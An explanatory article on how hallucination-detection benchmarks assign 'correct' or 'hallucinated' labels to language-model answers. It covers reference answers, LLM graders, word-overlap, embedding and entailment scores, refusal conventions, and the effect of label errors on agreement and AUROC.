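# Labelling model answers as correct or hallucinated by comparing them with reference answers

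## How a hallucination benchmark gets its labels

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported by any evidence. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, though they disagree about exactly which statements count. A hallucination detector scores how likely a model's answer is to be hallucinated. Testing a detector requires a set of answers, some labelled "correct" and others "hallucinated". A hallucination benchmark consists of such a set and a rule for scoring detectors on it.

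Most benchmarks of this kind get their labels automatically. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers take an existing dataset of questions with short reference answers and have a language model answer them. A labeller then compares each answer with the reference and marks it as hallucinated or not. The labeller can be a formula that counts shared words, a second language model told to grade the answers, or a person.

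Five datasets turn up again and again:

- TriviaQA has trivia questions, which often call for one specific fact.
- NQ-Open has questions that people really put to Google Search, with answers from Wikipedia.
- SQuAD is a reading-comprehension set with questions about Wikipedia passages.
- HotpotQA has questions that need facts from more than one document.
- TruthfulQA has questions that invite a common misconception as the answer.

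Researchers often leave out the passages that accompany SQuAD questions, so that the model has to answer from memory. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. When a question has several accepted reference answers, the model's answer usually has to match only one of them.

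### One question from start to finish

In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the dataset supplies the question "When was BSkyB's digital service launched?" (BSkyB was a British satellite broadcaster) and a one-sentence reference answer that gives the year as 1998. LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, answers "1 October 1998."

In that study, GPT-4 labelled answers of this length by comparing the two texts and deciding whether the proposed answer meant the same as the expected one. The model's date has the same year as the reference but adds a day and a month. A lenient grader would accept the added detail, but a strict one might not, and a formula that counts shared words would match only "1998".

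Semantic entropy, the detection method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, works without the reference answer. It has the model answer the same question several more times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how widely they spread over the groups. A wide spread suggests that the answer is arbitrary. In the example, one of the three extra answers gives only the year and two give the full date. The method treated these as different meanings, so it measured high entropy and flagged the answer. Naive entropy, a simpler measure based on the probability of the exact wording, did not flag it.

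The label determines which detector was right. If the labeller marked the answer correct, semantic entropy raised a false alarm and naive entropy did well; a hallucinated label reverses this result. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the problem to over-sensitive sorting and also point to the shortcomings of fixed reference answers.

### Where the truth comes in

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) reran 16 hallucination detectors under uniform conditions and grouped them by the access to the model they require. Some use only text, such as several answers to the same question. Others need the probabilities the model gave to each word or word-piece, and a third group needs its hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it produces the answer. None of them uses the reference answer. A detector that needed it would be of no use outside a benchmark, since someone who already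 has the right answer can check the model's answer against it.

So the label is the benchmark's only information about whether an answer is true. If the label is wrong, a correct prediction by the detector counts as an error, and no later step catches the mistake.

Some detectors are trained on labels. Farquhar and colleagues compare semantic entropy with one such detector, a classifier that uses the model's hidden states to predict whether the model answered correctly. They train it on questions with reference answers. The classifier learns which answers are correct only from the labels, so it is also trained on any mistakes the labeller makes.

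### Why people do not write the labels

A dataset can store the reference answer to a question once, but a label applies only to the model answer that was judged. Changing the model, the prompt or the random seed produces new answers, which even careful labels from an earlier experiment do not cover.

Labelling answers by hand takes too much work to repeat for every new model. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) used 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. That is 11,602 answers for each combination of model and prompt, or more than 46,000 for its two models and two prompts. Three people read each of the 200 answers in its human study. Valjakka and colleagues labelled 900 answers by hand, from three models on 300 questions. Their annotators had to check every specific claim in an answer against the reference, and could look elsewhere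 if the reference did not settle it.

Labels from earlier studies are of little help here because those studies used different models. Li and colleagues list the models originally used with the detectors they reran: GPT-3 for one, the LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral families for another, and OPT and early LLaMA models for a third. To compare the detectors on recent Llama and Qwen models, they had to generate and label every answer anew. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers, allowed it to mark an answer as an abstention, and left abstentions out of the scoring.

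Labelling methods vary between papers, and sometimes within one paper. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) labels SQuAD answers by a word-overlap score with a cut-off of 50, but for TriviaQA and NQ-Open it uses the model DeepSeek-V3 to judge, yes or no, whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. *DRIFT* (2026) gives GPT-4o the question, the reference and the answer and asks for a binary label, because two answers with the same meaning may share few words.

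### Counting the labeller's mistakes

A labeller can go wrong in two directions, and it helps to fix the names. Take "hallucinated" as the positive label, as Li and colleagues do. A false positive is then an answer that is not hallucinated but carries the label "hallucinated". A false negative is an answer that is hallucinated but does not carry that label. (Some papers have it the other way round: an appendix to *The Illusion of Progress* calls a correct answer with the label "incorrect" a false negative.)

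In a rather extreme case from Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 graded 300 answers by Mistral-7B, a small open model, and a person labelled the same 300. The paper reports the two kinds of error and the share of answers the person labelled hallucinated, 51%. The other two cells of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Person: hallucinated | Person: not hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: hallucinated** | 153 (true positives, TP) | 144 (false positives, FP) |
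| **Grader: not hallucinated** | 0 (false negatives, FN) | 3 (true negatives, TN) |

Four rates sum up such a table:

| Rate | Formula | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of "hallucinated" labels that are right | 153 / 297 = 0.52 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of hallucinated answers that get the label | 153 / 153 = 1.00 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of non-hallucinated answers with the wrong label | 144 / 147 = 0.98 |
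| False-negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | share of hallucinated answers with the wrong label | 0 / 153 = 0.00 |

This grader's perfect recall is misleading, because it caught every hallucination only by labelling 297 of the 300 answers "hallucinated". The excess labels came more from its prompt than from a lack of ability. Under the prompt, the grader had to count any claim that the reference did not support as a hallucination, whereas the person counted only contradictions and false details.

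The same formulas are also used to evaluate detectors. *HalluScan* (2026), for example, defines precision as the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated. Here the detector's flag replaces the grader's label in the table above. If the benchmark is labelled automatically, the labeller's output also replaces the person's judgment, so a detector can lose precision by correctly flagging a hallucination that the labeller missed.

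### Agreement beyond chance

The grader and the person gave the same label to 156 answers, or 52%. This agreement seems low, and it may mean even less than it seems to. That depends on how often the two would agree if the grader assigned its labels without reading the answers.

The person used the label "hallucinated" for 51% of the answers and the grader for 99%. Two unrelated labellers with these habits would both say "hallucinated" for 0.51 × 0.99 of the answers and both say "not hallucinated" for 0.49 × 0.01 of them, which adds up to an agreement of 0.51. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the labellers fill:

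kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. The table below lists the grader alongside a second person, who labelled a different selection of 300 answers from the same study.

| | Person and grader | Person and second person |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 156 of 300 | 271 of 300 |
| Observed agreement | 0.52 | 0.90 |
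| Chance agreement | 0.51 | about 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Kappa matters most when one label is much more common than the other. In this study, the person marked about 30% of the TriviaQA answers as hallucinated. A labeller that called every answer correct would agree with the person about 70% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

### Scoring the detector

A detector returns a score, and turning the score into a flag requires a cut-off. The main metric usually reported, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing one. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. This probability equals the area under the curve that plots the detector's recall against its false-positive rate as the cut-off varies, which is where the name comes from.

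AUROC measures how often a detector scores a hallucinated answer above a correct one, counting ties as half. Suppose a detector gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each correct one makes nine pairs. The hallucinated answers at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three correct answers, so six pairs are in the right order. The one at 0.4 scores higher than two correct answers, which adds two more. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector that scores answers at random gets 0.5 on average, and one that scores every hallucinated answer above every correct one gets 1.

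Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because only the order of the scores matters. The labels matter a great deal, because they determine which group each answer belongs to. If the labeller wrongly marks the correct answer that scored 0.6 as hallucinated, there are eight pairs, the detector puts all eight in order, and its AUROC is 1.

Full-size benchmarks can have the same problem. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that noise in the test labels biases the measured performance of detectors. Janiak and colleagues scored six detectors twice on the same Mistral-7B answers to NQ-Open, once with labels from a word-overlap formula and once with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The formula labelled 7.8% of the answers as correct, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.0% as correct. With the formula's labels, eRank, a measure of how varied the model's hidden states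 are, came first at 0.925, and semantic entropy came fourth at 0.836. With GPT-4o-mini's labels, semantic entropy came first at 0.729, and eRank dropped to 0.678. Both labellers make mistakes, so it is unclear what a detector's score means with either set of labels.

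## Choosing what counts as a hallucination

A benchmark builder has to choose a rule for what counts as a hallucination before anyone can count the labeller's mistakes, because a label can be wrong only relative to such a rule. In the BSkyB example, the model's answer added a day and a month to the year in the reference. The builder would probably accept this if the model only had to give the same answer as the reference, but would reject it if the reference had to support every detail. If the answer had to be true, the builder would need to look up the date.

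### The same answer as the reference

People who evaluate question-answering systems have long had to decide when an answer in different words is as good as the stored one. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, give a definition with two conditions. A model's answer is a good answer in place of the reference if

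- it contains at least the relevant information in the reference and omits none of it, and
- it adds no misleading information and no excessive superfluous information.

Whether a missing word makes an answer wrong depends on the question. For "What types of teachers are retiring the most?", the answer "secondary school" is as good as the reference, "secondary school teachers". But for a question about typical weather in Southern California, where the reference is "infrequent rain", the answer "rain" is wrong because it omits "infrequent".

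The comparison runs in one direction, so an answer can be more complete than the reference and still pass. For a question about which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, the reference was "HIV/AIDS", and raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication". If the longer answer were the reference, the shorter one would probably fail for leaving something out.

Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 ratings under this definition and trained a model on them. At first they asked raters only whether the second answer could replace the first. Raters were often confused about the details, so the researchers wrote out the conditions in the question. They also avoided the word "equivalence", which people might interpret differently. With the final wording, two random ratings of the same example agreed 92% of the time.

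Raters in that study could check additions against the Wikipedia passages the answers came from. A chatbot that answers from memory can add anything, so the rater has to find out whether an addition is true to tell whether it is misleading.

*When Answers Stray from Questions* uses a much shorter version of this criterion, a yes/no question about meaning. The question doesn't specify how to label an answer that contains the reference answer and a bit more.

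### Support, contradiction and truth

Valjakka and colleagues define two other criteria, reference faithfulness and factual correctness, as formulas. Each gives 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 otherwise:

y_faith(a, R) = 1[∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊭ c]

y_fact(a, R) = 1[∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | the model's answer |
| R | the set of reference answers to the question |
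| claims(a) | the individual factual claims in the answer |
| ∃ c ∈ claims(a) : | the answer has at least one claim c for which the following holds |
| R ⊨ c | the reference gives sufficient evidence for c |
| R ⊭ c | the reference does not give sufficient evidence for c |
| R ⊨ ¬c | the reference contradicts c |
| verifiable(c) | c is a specific factual claim, such as a date, name or number |
| true(c) | the annotators judge c to be correct |
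| ∨, ∧, ¬ | or, and, not |
| 1[...] | 1 if the condition in the brackets holds, 0 if it does not |

An answer fails on faithfulness if it makes any claim that the reference does not support. It fails on factual correctness if any of its claims contradicts the reference or is both specific and false.

Some of the notation is idealised. Labelling an answer does not require splitting it into claims first. "True" means that annotators who can consult Wikipedia and the web judge the claim to be true, and "contradicts" means that it directly conflicts with what the reference asserts. For example, "Lyon" conflicts with "Paris" as an answer to a question about the capital of France, even though it is not the logical negation of "Paris".

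The important difference is between a claim c that the reference R does not support (R ⊭ c) and one that it contradicts (R ⊨ ¬c). The first condition is weaker because it also covers claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. A true reference cannot support a false claim, so every factually incorrect answer is also unfaithful, and the two labels can differ only when a factually correct answer is unfaithful. If a benchmark is meant to measure factual correctness, a labeller that applies faithfulness perfectly will produce false positives and no false negatives. The GPT-5.4 grader, whose errors were all false positives, had a faithfulness prompt.

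This pattern does not hold when the reference is wrong, and factual correctness does not fully protect against this. The first half of y_fact does not depend on whether the answer is true, so a true answer that contradicts a wrong reference still gets a 1.

The choice matters more when the reference is short. The reference "Paris" only states which city is the capital. If an answer adds five true facts about the city, the reference doesn't cover them, and any one of them is enough for a faithfulness labeller to mark the answer as hallucinated. The models in the study by Valjakka and colleagues had room to add such facts, since their system prompt was just "You are a helpful assistant" and they could write up to 96 or 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the model.

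### Six answers about the capital of France

The table below applies the three criteria to possible answers to "What is the capital of France?", with "Paris" as the reference. The false date, "Lyon" and "I am not sure" come from the annotation guide of Valjakka and colleagues. Their example of a true addition is "Paris, the capital of France", but the question and reference together already imply that, so the table uses a detail they don't imply. In the second column, "hallucinated" is a benchmark's label for any answer that fails the comparison with the reference.

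| Answer | Same answer as the reference | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | not hallucinated | not hallucinated | not hallucinated |
| "Paris, which lies on the Seine." | not hallucinated, unless the rater finds the detail excessive | hallucinated | not hallucinated |
| "Paris, founded in 1887." | hallucinated | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| "Lyon." | hallucinated | hallucinated | hallucinated |
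| "I am not sure." | hallucinated | not hallucinated | not hallucinated |
| "A large city in Europe." | hallucinated | hallucinated on a strict reading | not hallucinated |

The criteria agree on the bare "Paris", the false date and "Lyon". They disagree on the answer mentioning the Seine, as the formulas predict, and on the two answers that don't commit to a city.

"I am not sure" contains no claim about France, so neither formula flags it. It fails under Bulian and colleagues' definition because it omits the only relevant information. This is a reason to keep the same-answer criterion separate from faithfulness. Valjakka and colleagues, describing how Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare meanings, group the two together because GPT-4 did not separately check whether the answer was true. Their reasoning is partly right, but an answer can be entirely faithful to the reference and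 still omit everything the question asked about.

"A large city in Europe" is harder to label. The word "Paris" alone doesn't show that the city is large or European, so a labeller who may not use outside knowledge has to call the claim unsupported, while one who knows where Paris is would accept it. For factual correctness, Valjakka and colleagues state that a vague or incomplete answer is not a hallucination unless it contradicts the reference or contains a specific false claim. Their prompt for graders describes such answers as incorrect but not hallucinated. A benchmark that labels every answer either "correct" or "hallucinated" can't make this distinction.

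### When the model has a source document

Faithfulness is usually the right criterion for summarisation. Suppose a model summarises a news article about a company and adds, from memory, the year the company was founded. Even if the year is right, readers will assume it comes from the article. The same applies to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and the model answers from them. Valjakka and colleagues exempt both tasks from their criticism.

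Research on summarisation distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. An extrinsic addition can be true, so this taxonomy cannot replace fact-checking.

A document is also a fairer standard than a one-word answer, because it can support many claims and the model has been told to stick to it. A reference answer such as "Paris" answers one question and leaves out other true things a model might say about the city.

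Even with short references, faithfulness is easier to label because the labeller needs only the question, the reference and the answer, whereas checking factual correctness sometimes requires a search. Valjakka and colleagues did not record how often their annotators looked beyond the reference, so we don't know how many of their 900 labels depend on outside sources. Still, for trivia questions with short references, factual correctness is closer to what most people mean by a hallucination. Faithfulness is a substitute that gives wrong labels mainly when answers include extra detail.

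A single rule for both kinds of task can be ambiguous. Li and colleagues use the same grading prompt for 17 datasets, which include summaries as well as trivia. They describe a response as hallucinated if it "introduces unsupported content", but the wording in the prompt is "introduces fabricated facts". If the reference is "Paris" and an answer also mentions the Seine, the answer is a hallucination under the description, because the reference doesn't support the added detail, but correct under the prompt, because the detail isn't fabricated.

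### Refusals

A model that replies "I don't know" makes no false claim, but it also does not answer the question. Researchers usually have a separate rule for labelling these replies, and the choice of rule can change a large share of the labels.

*The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini first sorted the answers into "correct", "incorrect" and "refuse", and the researchers then treated "refuse" as hallucinated. With few-shot prompts, which begin with a few example questions and answers, Llama-3.1-8B refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions. The convention alone therefore decides about 19% of the labels. GPT-4o-mini judged 29.2% of the answers correct, which leaves about 1,864 that are wrong. The share of hallucinated answers then depends on what happens to the refusals:

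| Treatment of refusals | Hallucinated answers | Answers scored | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 2,556 | 3,610 | 71% |
| Not hallucinated | 1,864 | 3,610 | 52% |
| Left out | 1,864 | 2,918 | 64% |

The effect varies a lot with the prompt and the dataset. Without examples in the prompt, the same model refused only 139 of the same questions. On TriviaQA with few-shot prompts, it refused 95 of 3,842 questions, too few to matter much. On SQuAD it refused 924 of 4,150 (22.3%), more than the 18.3% of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct. If those refusals were labelled "not hallucinated", they would make up more than half of that group, and the benchmark would largely test whether a detector can tell a refusal from a wrong answer.

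Labelling refusals as hallucinated causes problems for some detectors, such as those based on semantic entropy. If a model refuses a question every time, its answers all mean the same thing, so their semantic entropy is low and the detector treats the refusal as safe. Each such refusal then counts as an error by the detector, although the model said nothing false.

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) puts refusals and hallucinations under one label because its aim is to find a factually correct response where one exists, and a refusal is no more useful for that than a false answer. The researchers estimated how common refusals were by searching for phrases such as "don't know" and "can't". This overcounts refusals because the search also catches an answer that mentions a Puff Daddy song with "can't" in the title.

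*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) labels a response as factual if it contains the text of a reference answer and as a hallucination otherwise. The method has no separate check for refusals, which normally lack that text and so count as hallucinations by default.

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, labels an explicit "I don't know" as truthful. It labels a response as hallucinated only when the model commits to an answer that does not match the reference. Even researchers who work together don't have a fixed convention. Four of *CHORD*'s five authors also worked on the benchmark by Li and colleagues (2026), which leaves abstentions out of the scoring.

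Leaving refusals out can exclude responses that agree with the reference answer, because the reference answer is sometimes a refusal. One worked example in Li and colleagues' grading prompt is a question about the core temperature of a distant planet, with "Unknown" as the acceptable answer. The model says that it doesn't have enough data, which the example shows as an abstention, so this response would not be scored.

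*KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know rather than how well detectors work, reports refusals as a separate class. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable answers 38.80% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30.00% of cases and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more. If refusals had counted as hallucinations, both models would have had a rate of 61.20%. The benchmark also shows that a low hallucination rate can come with frequent refusals, as GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 55.93% of the questions.

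Storing refusals as a third label, separate from correct and hallucinated answers, lets anyone merge the labels later to suit their purpose. With only two labels, they would have to go back to the answers to identify the refusals.

### The core answer or every claim

Another choice is whether to count an answer as a hallucination when its core answer, meaning the part that responds to the question, is correct but another detail is false. "Paris, founded in 1887" is enough for someone who only wants to know the capital, but someone who copies the whole sentence into an essay also copies the false founding date.

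Both formulas apply to the whole answer, because ∃ means that one bad claim is enough to make it a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues add that a correct core answer does not make up for a false detail elsewhere. By contrast, the text search in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* accepts any response that contains the reference text, so "Paris, founded in 1887" passes, and so would "Lyon, not Paris". The paper acknowledges that these labels do not verify every claim in a response.

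Grader prompts often don't make clear how to label a correct answer that includes a false detail. In the prompt of Li and colleagues, an answer is correct if it aligns with an acceptable answer and a hallucination if it introduces fabricated facts. If the reference answer is Paris, "Paris, founded in 1887" meets both definitions, and the prompt has no rule for that case. The prompt in *The Illusion of Progress* relies on examples. It includes a correct answer with harmless extra detail about Iron Man films but no correct answer with a false detail, so GPT-4o-mini had no guidance on how to label one.

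Labelling the whole answer makes longer answers more likely to count as hallucinated. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with one claim then counts as hallucinated 5% of the time, and an answer with ten claims 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the labeller looks only at the core answer, the extra claims don't affect the label.

Another option is to label each claim separately. Farquhar and colleagues did this for paragraph-length biographies. They had GPT-4 split each biography into factual claims, then marked every claim as true or false by hand. For shorter answers, they had GPT-4 compare the whole answer with the reference, so their study uses two criteria. Li and colleagues labelled whole responses because smaller units are hard to define consistently across question answering, summaries, computer code and the other tasks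 in their benchmark. Even when claims are labelled separately, someone has to decide whether a true claim that the reference doesn't support counts as a hallucination.

A yes/no label for the whole answer also hides how wrong the answer is. "Lyon" and "Paris, founded in 1887" get the same label, and so do a biography with one wrong date among thirty facts and a biography that is entirely invented. AUROC compares hallucinated answers only with non-hallucinated ones, so scoring "Lyon" higher than "Paris, founded in 1887" doesn't improve a detector's AUROC.

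The rating form of Bulian and colleagues preserves some of this information. Raters first say whether the answer is completely different from the reference. If an answer is not completely different but still fails, they say whether it removes important information and whether it adds misleading or excessive information. Bulian and colleagues then reduce these replies to a single verdict, but benchmark developers could publish both. That would add little work, since the rater has already read both answers.

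## Labelling with a similarity score and a threshold

The labelling method that takes the least compute uses a formula to score how similar an answer is to its reference. Answers that score below a threshold count as hallucinated, and the rest count as correct. The threshold is necessary because calculating AUROC requires a binary label for each answer.

The oldest of these scores count the words shared by the answer and the reference. Others compare a neural network's representations of the two texts, or estimate whether one text follows from the other. All of these scores use only the answer, the reference and sometimes the question.

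### Counting shared words

Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. It needs no threshold, but it rejects "It's Paris" when the reference is "Paris". *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), the paper that introduced semantic entropy, compared exact match with a more lenient rule on answers from OPT-30B, an open model from Meta. On TriviaQA, exact match accepted 39.4% of the answers and the lenient rule accepted 50.6%. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the figures were 64.6% and 82.4%.

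Token F1 gives partial credit. A token here is a whole word or number. Suppose the answer has n tokens, the reference has m, and the two share s of them in any order. Then

precision = s / n

recall = s / m

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2s / (m + n)

Precision, recall and F1 here describe the overlap between the answer and the reference, not the accuracy of the labeller. Extra words in the answer lower the precision, and missing words lower the recall. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. SQuAD's version drops "a", "an" and "the" before counting. ROUGE-1, from summarisation research, is nearly the same measure without that step.

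ROUGE-L also takes word order into account. It replaces s with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference is "France beat Brazil" and the answer is "Brazil beat France", token F1 is 1 because all three tokens match. The longest common subsequence has only one token, so the ROUGE-L F1 is 2/6, or 0.33. The answer still passes a threshold of 0.3, even though it reverses the result.

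A wrong answer can also pass when the word order is unchanged. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a question about the number of episodes in a season of *Grey's Anatomy*, where the reference is "24 episodes" and the answer is "23 episodes". One of the two tokens matches, so F1 is 0.5. The score gives "episodes" as much weight as the number, although only the number answers the question.

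### The length penalty

The most frequent ROUGE error that *The Illusion of Progress* reports is labelling correct answers as hallucinated when they are written as full sentences. For example, the reference answer to "When was *Pride and Prejudice* written?" is "1813", and the model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813."

The answer has 12 tokens and shares one with the reference. Its precision is 1/12, its recall is 1, and its ROUGE-L F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. At a threshold of 0.3 it counts as hallucinated, although it contains the whole reference.

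The same calculation works for any answer that contains all m tokens of the reference in order. The longest common subsequence then has m tokens, so the score is 2m / (m + n). The answer passes a threshold t if

2m / (m + n) ≥ t

2m ≥ t(m + n)

n ≤ m(2/t − 1)

This is the greatest length at which an answer that contains the reference can still pass:

| Tokens in the reference | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
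|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 38 | 11 | 6 |
| 5 | 95 | 28 | 15 |

When the reference is one word, an answer must be short to pass the usual thresholds. With the reference "1813" and a threshold of 0.3, "It was published in 1813" has five tokens and passes with a score of 0.33. Adding "first" makes six tokens and lowers the score to 0.29, so the answer is labelled hallucinated.

Minor software details can have the same effect. "The capital of France is Paris" has six tokens, so its ROUGE-L F1 against the reference "Paris" is 0.29, below a threshold of 0.3. SQuAD's token F1 drops "the", leaving five tokens and a score of 0.33, so the answer passes. "Published in 1813" scores exactly 0.5 against the reference "1813", so at a threshold of 0.5 its label depends on whether the paper requires a score above the threshold or accepts one equal to it.

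*The Illusion of Progress* found that responses of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. This is because, under the score's formula, a 100-token answer can reach a threshold of 0.3 only if the reference has at least 18 tokens, and trivia questions rarely have references that long.

The prompt therefore affects the labels by changing how long the answers are. The same study prompted Mistral-7B to answer "as briefly as possible", once with no examples and once with five that had short answers, such as "Paris" and "Cheetah". On TriviaQA, the examples raised the share of answers that ROUGE-L accepted from 29.0% to 53.8%. The share of the same answers that GPT-4o-mini graded as correct rose only from 64.8% to 69.7%, so most of the apparent improvement under ROUGE-L probably came from the answers being shorter.

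### Using recall alone

ROUGE-L recall avoids the length penalty because it divides the length of the common subsequence by m alone. The *Pride and Prejudice* answer gets a recall of 1, and so would a page about Jane Austen that mentioned 1813. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues set the threshold for recall at 1 in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), so an answer passes only if it contains every token of the reference in order.

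This rule doesn't discourage guessing. The answer "It was 1811, 1813 or 1815" passes because it contains the reference, 1813, even though it gives three different years. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model can exploit the rule by giving several wrong answers alongside the right one. An answer that mentions 1813 only to reject it would also pass.

Another problem is that the subsequence can have gaps. If the reference is "New York", the answer "A new station opened in York" has a recall of 1 if the software ignores capitals. Searching for the reference as one continuous phrase would reject this answer, but it would still accept the list of years.

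Lowering the threshold for recall brings back the errors of partial overlap. At 0.5, "23 episodes" passes as a match for "24 episodes".

### When there are several references

If a question has several reference answers, evaluators usually score the model's answer against each one and keep the highest score, as in SQuAD's token F1 metric. Averaging the scores would penalise an answer for matching one accepted wording and not the others.

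When the score is the maximum over all references, adding a reference can raise it but never lower it. Longer references do the most to reduce the length penalty. If the dataset also accepted "published in 1813" as an answer to the *Pride and Prejudice* question, the model's answer would share three tokens with that reference and score 6/15, or 0.4, which passes the 0.3 threshold. The same answer can therefore get different labels on two datasets with the same questions, because one lists more accepted wordings.

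Each added reference also gives a wrong answer another chance to share a few words.

### Comparing embeddings

Counting shared words gives no credit for synonyms. In another example from *The Illusion of Progress*, a question asks for one element that a topographic map shows. The reference is "Relief" and the model answers "Elevation", which means much the same on a map but scores 0.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text inside a neural network. Texts with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, and the usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

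cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two lists, and |u| is the length of u as a vector. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

BERTScore applies this token by token. BERT, an older language model from Google, gives each token an embedding that depends on the words around it. Write a₁ to aₙ for the embeddings of the answer's tokens and r₁ to rₘ for those of the reference. Each token is then paired with the most similar token in the other text:

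precision = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, rⱼ)

recall = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(aᵢ, rⱼ)

F1 combines precision and recall as before. Extra words still lower precision, but less than they do when matching words are counted, because even a poor match usually has a similarity well above 0.

Sentence embeddings are simpler to compare. SentenceBERT, a model trained for this purpose, turns the whole answer into one embedding and the whole reference into another, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two.

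Both methods tend to give high scores to answers that are related to the reference but different from it. Neural networks learn embeddings largely from the contexts in which words appear, so "Paris" and "Lyon", which appear in similar contexts, have similar embeddings. "23 episodes" and "24 episodes" are even closer, because BERTScore matches "episodes" with "episodes" and "23" with "24", a nearby number. The score measures how related the texts are overall, even though a single token determines whether the answer is correct in these examples.

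A better threshold can't always fix this. If "23 episodes" scores higher against "24 episodes" than "Elevation" does against "Relief", any threshold that accepts the synonym also accepts the wrong number.

Length also remains a difficulty. The embedding of the sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* has to represent the novel, its author and its publication, while the embedding of "1813" represents only a number. Their similarity may well fall below a cosine threshold of 0.9, even though the sentence is correct.

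BLEURT replaces the fixed comparison with a trained model that takes a reference and a candidate text and returns a single number. Its developers started from BERT and trained it to predict people's ratings of machine translations. Du, Xiao and Li used BLEURT to label answers for *HaloScope* (2024), a detector that learns from unlabelled model outputs. A translation with one wrong digit can still be mostly good, so a model trained on translation ratings may penalise a wrong digit less heavily than a trivia benchmark should.

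### Testing entailment

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. A natural-language-inference (NLI) model takes two texts, the premise and the hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The probability of entailment can serve as a similarity score, but unlike the scores above, it depends on which text is the premise.

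Short answers need the question as context. Farquhar and colleagues point out that "Paris" entails nothing by itself because it isn't a statement, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris." Kuhn and colleagues therefore attached the question to both texts before running their NLI model. They used that model in the detector to group answers that entail each other, but labelled the answers with ROUGE-L.

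With "Paris" as the reference, the two directions give different results:

| Answer | Does the reference entail the answer? | Does the answer entail the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| "It's Paris." | yes | yes |
| "Paris, which lies on the Seine." | no | yes |
| "A city in France." | yes | no |
| "Lyon." | no | no |

The test from reference to answer applies reference faithfulness. The test from answer to reference checks whether the answer includes the information in the reference. It ignores additions, so "Paris, founded in 1887" passes. If both tests are required, the answer must mean the same as the reference.

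None of these tests measures factual correctness. A benchmark could instead count only answers that contradict the reference as hallucinations. This would catch "Lyon" but miss the false founding date, because the reference "Paris" doesn't contradict it.

Entailment can also be too strict about wording. A novel published in 1813 may have been written earlier, so "published in 1813" doesn't strictly entail "written in 1813". A person would probably overlook the difference, since the reference gives the year of publication.

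Valjakka and colleagues used T5-11B, a Google model trained on several NLI datasets, to test whether the reference entailed the answer. They labelled an answer hallucinated if the probability of entailment was below 0.5. Their published error counts imply that this rule labelled 863 of the 900 answers hallucinated, while the main human annotator labelled 401. Such a high count is to be expected from a faithfulness test when the answers are chatty and the references very short.

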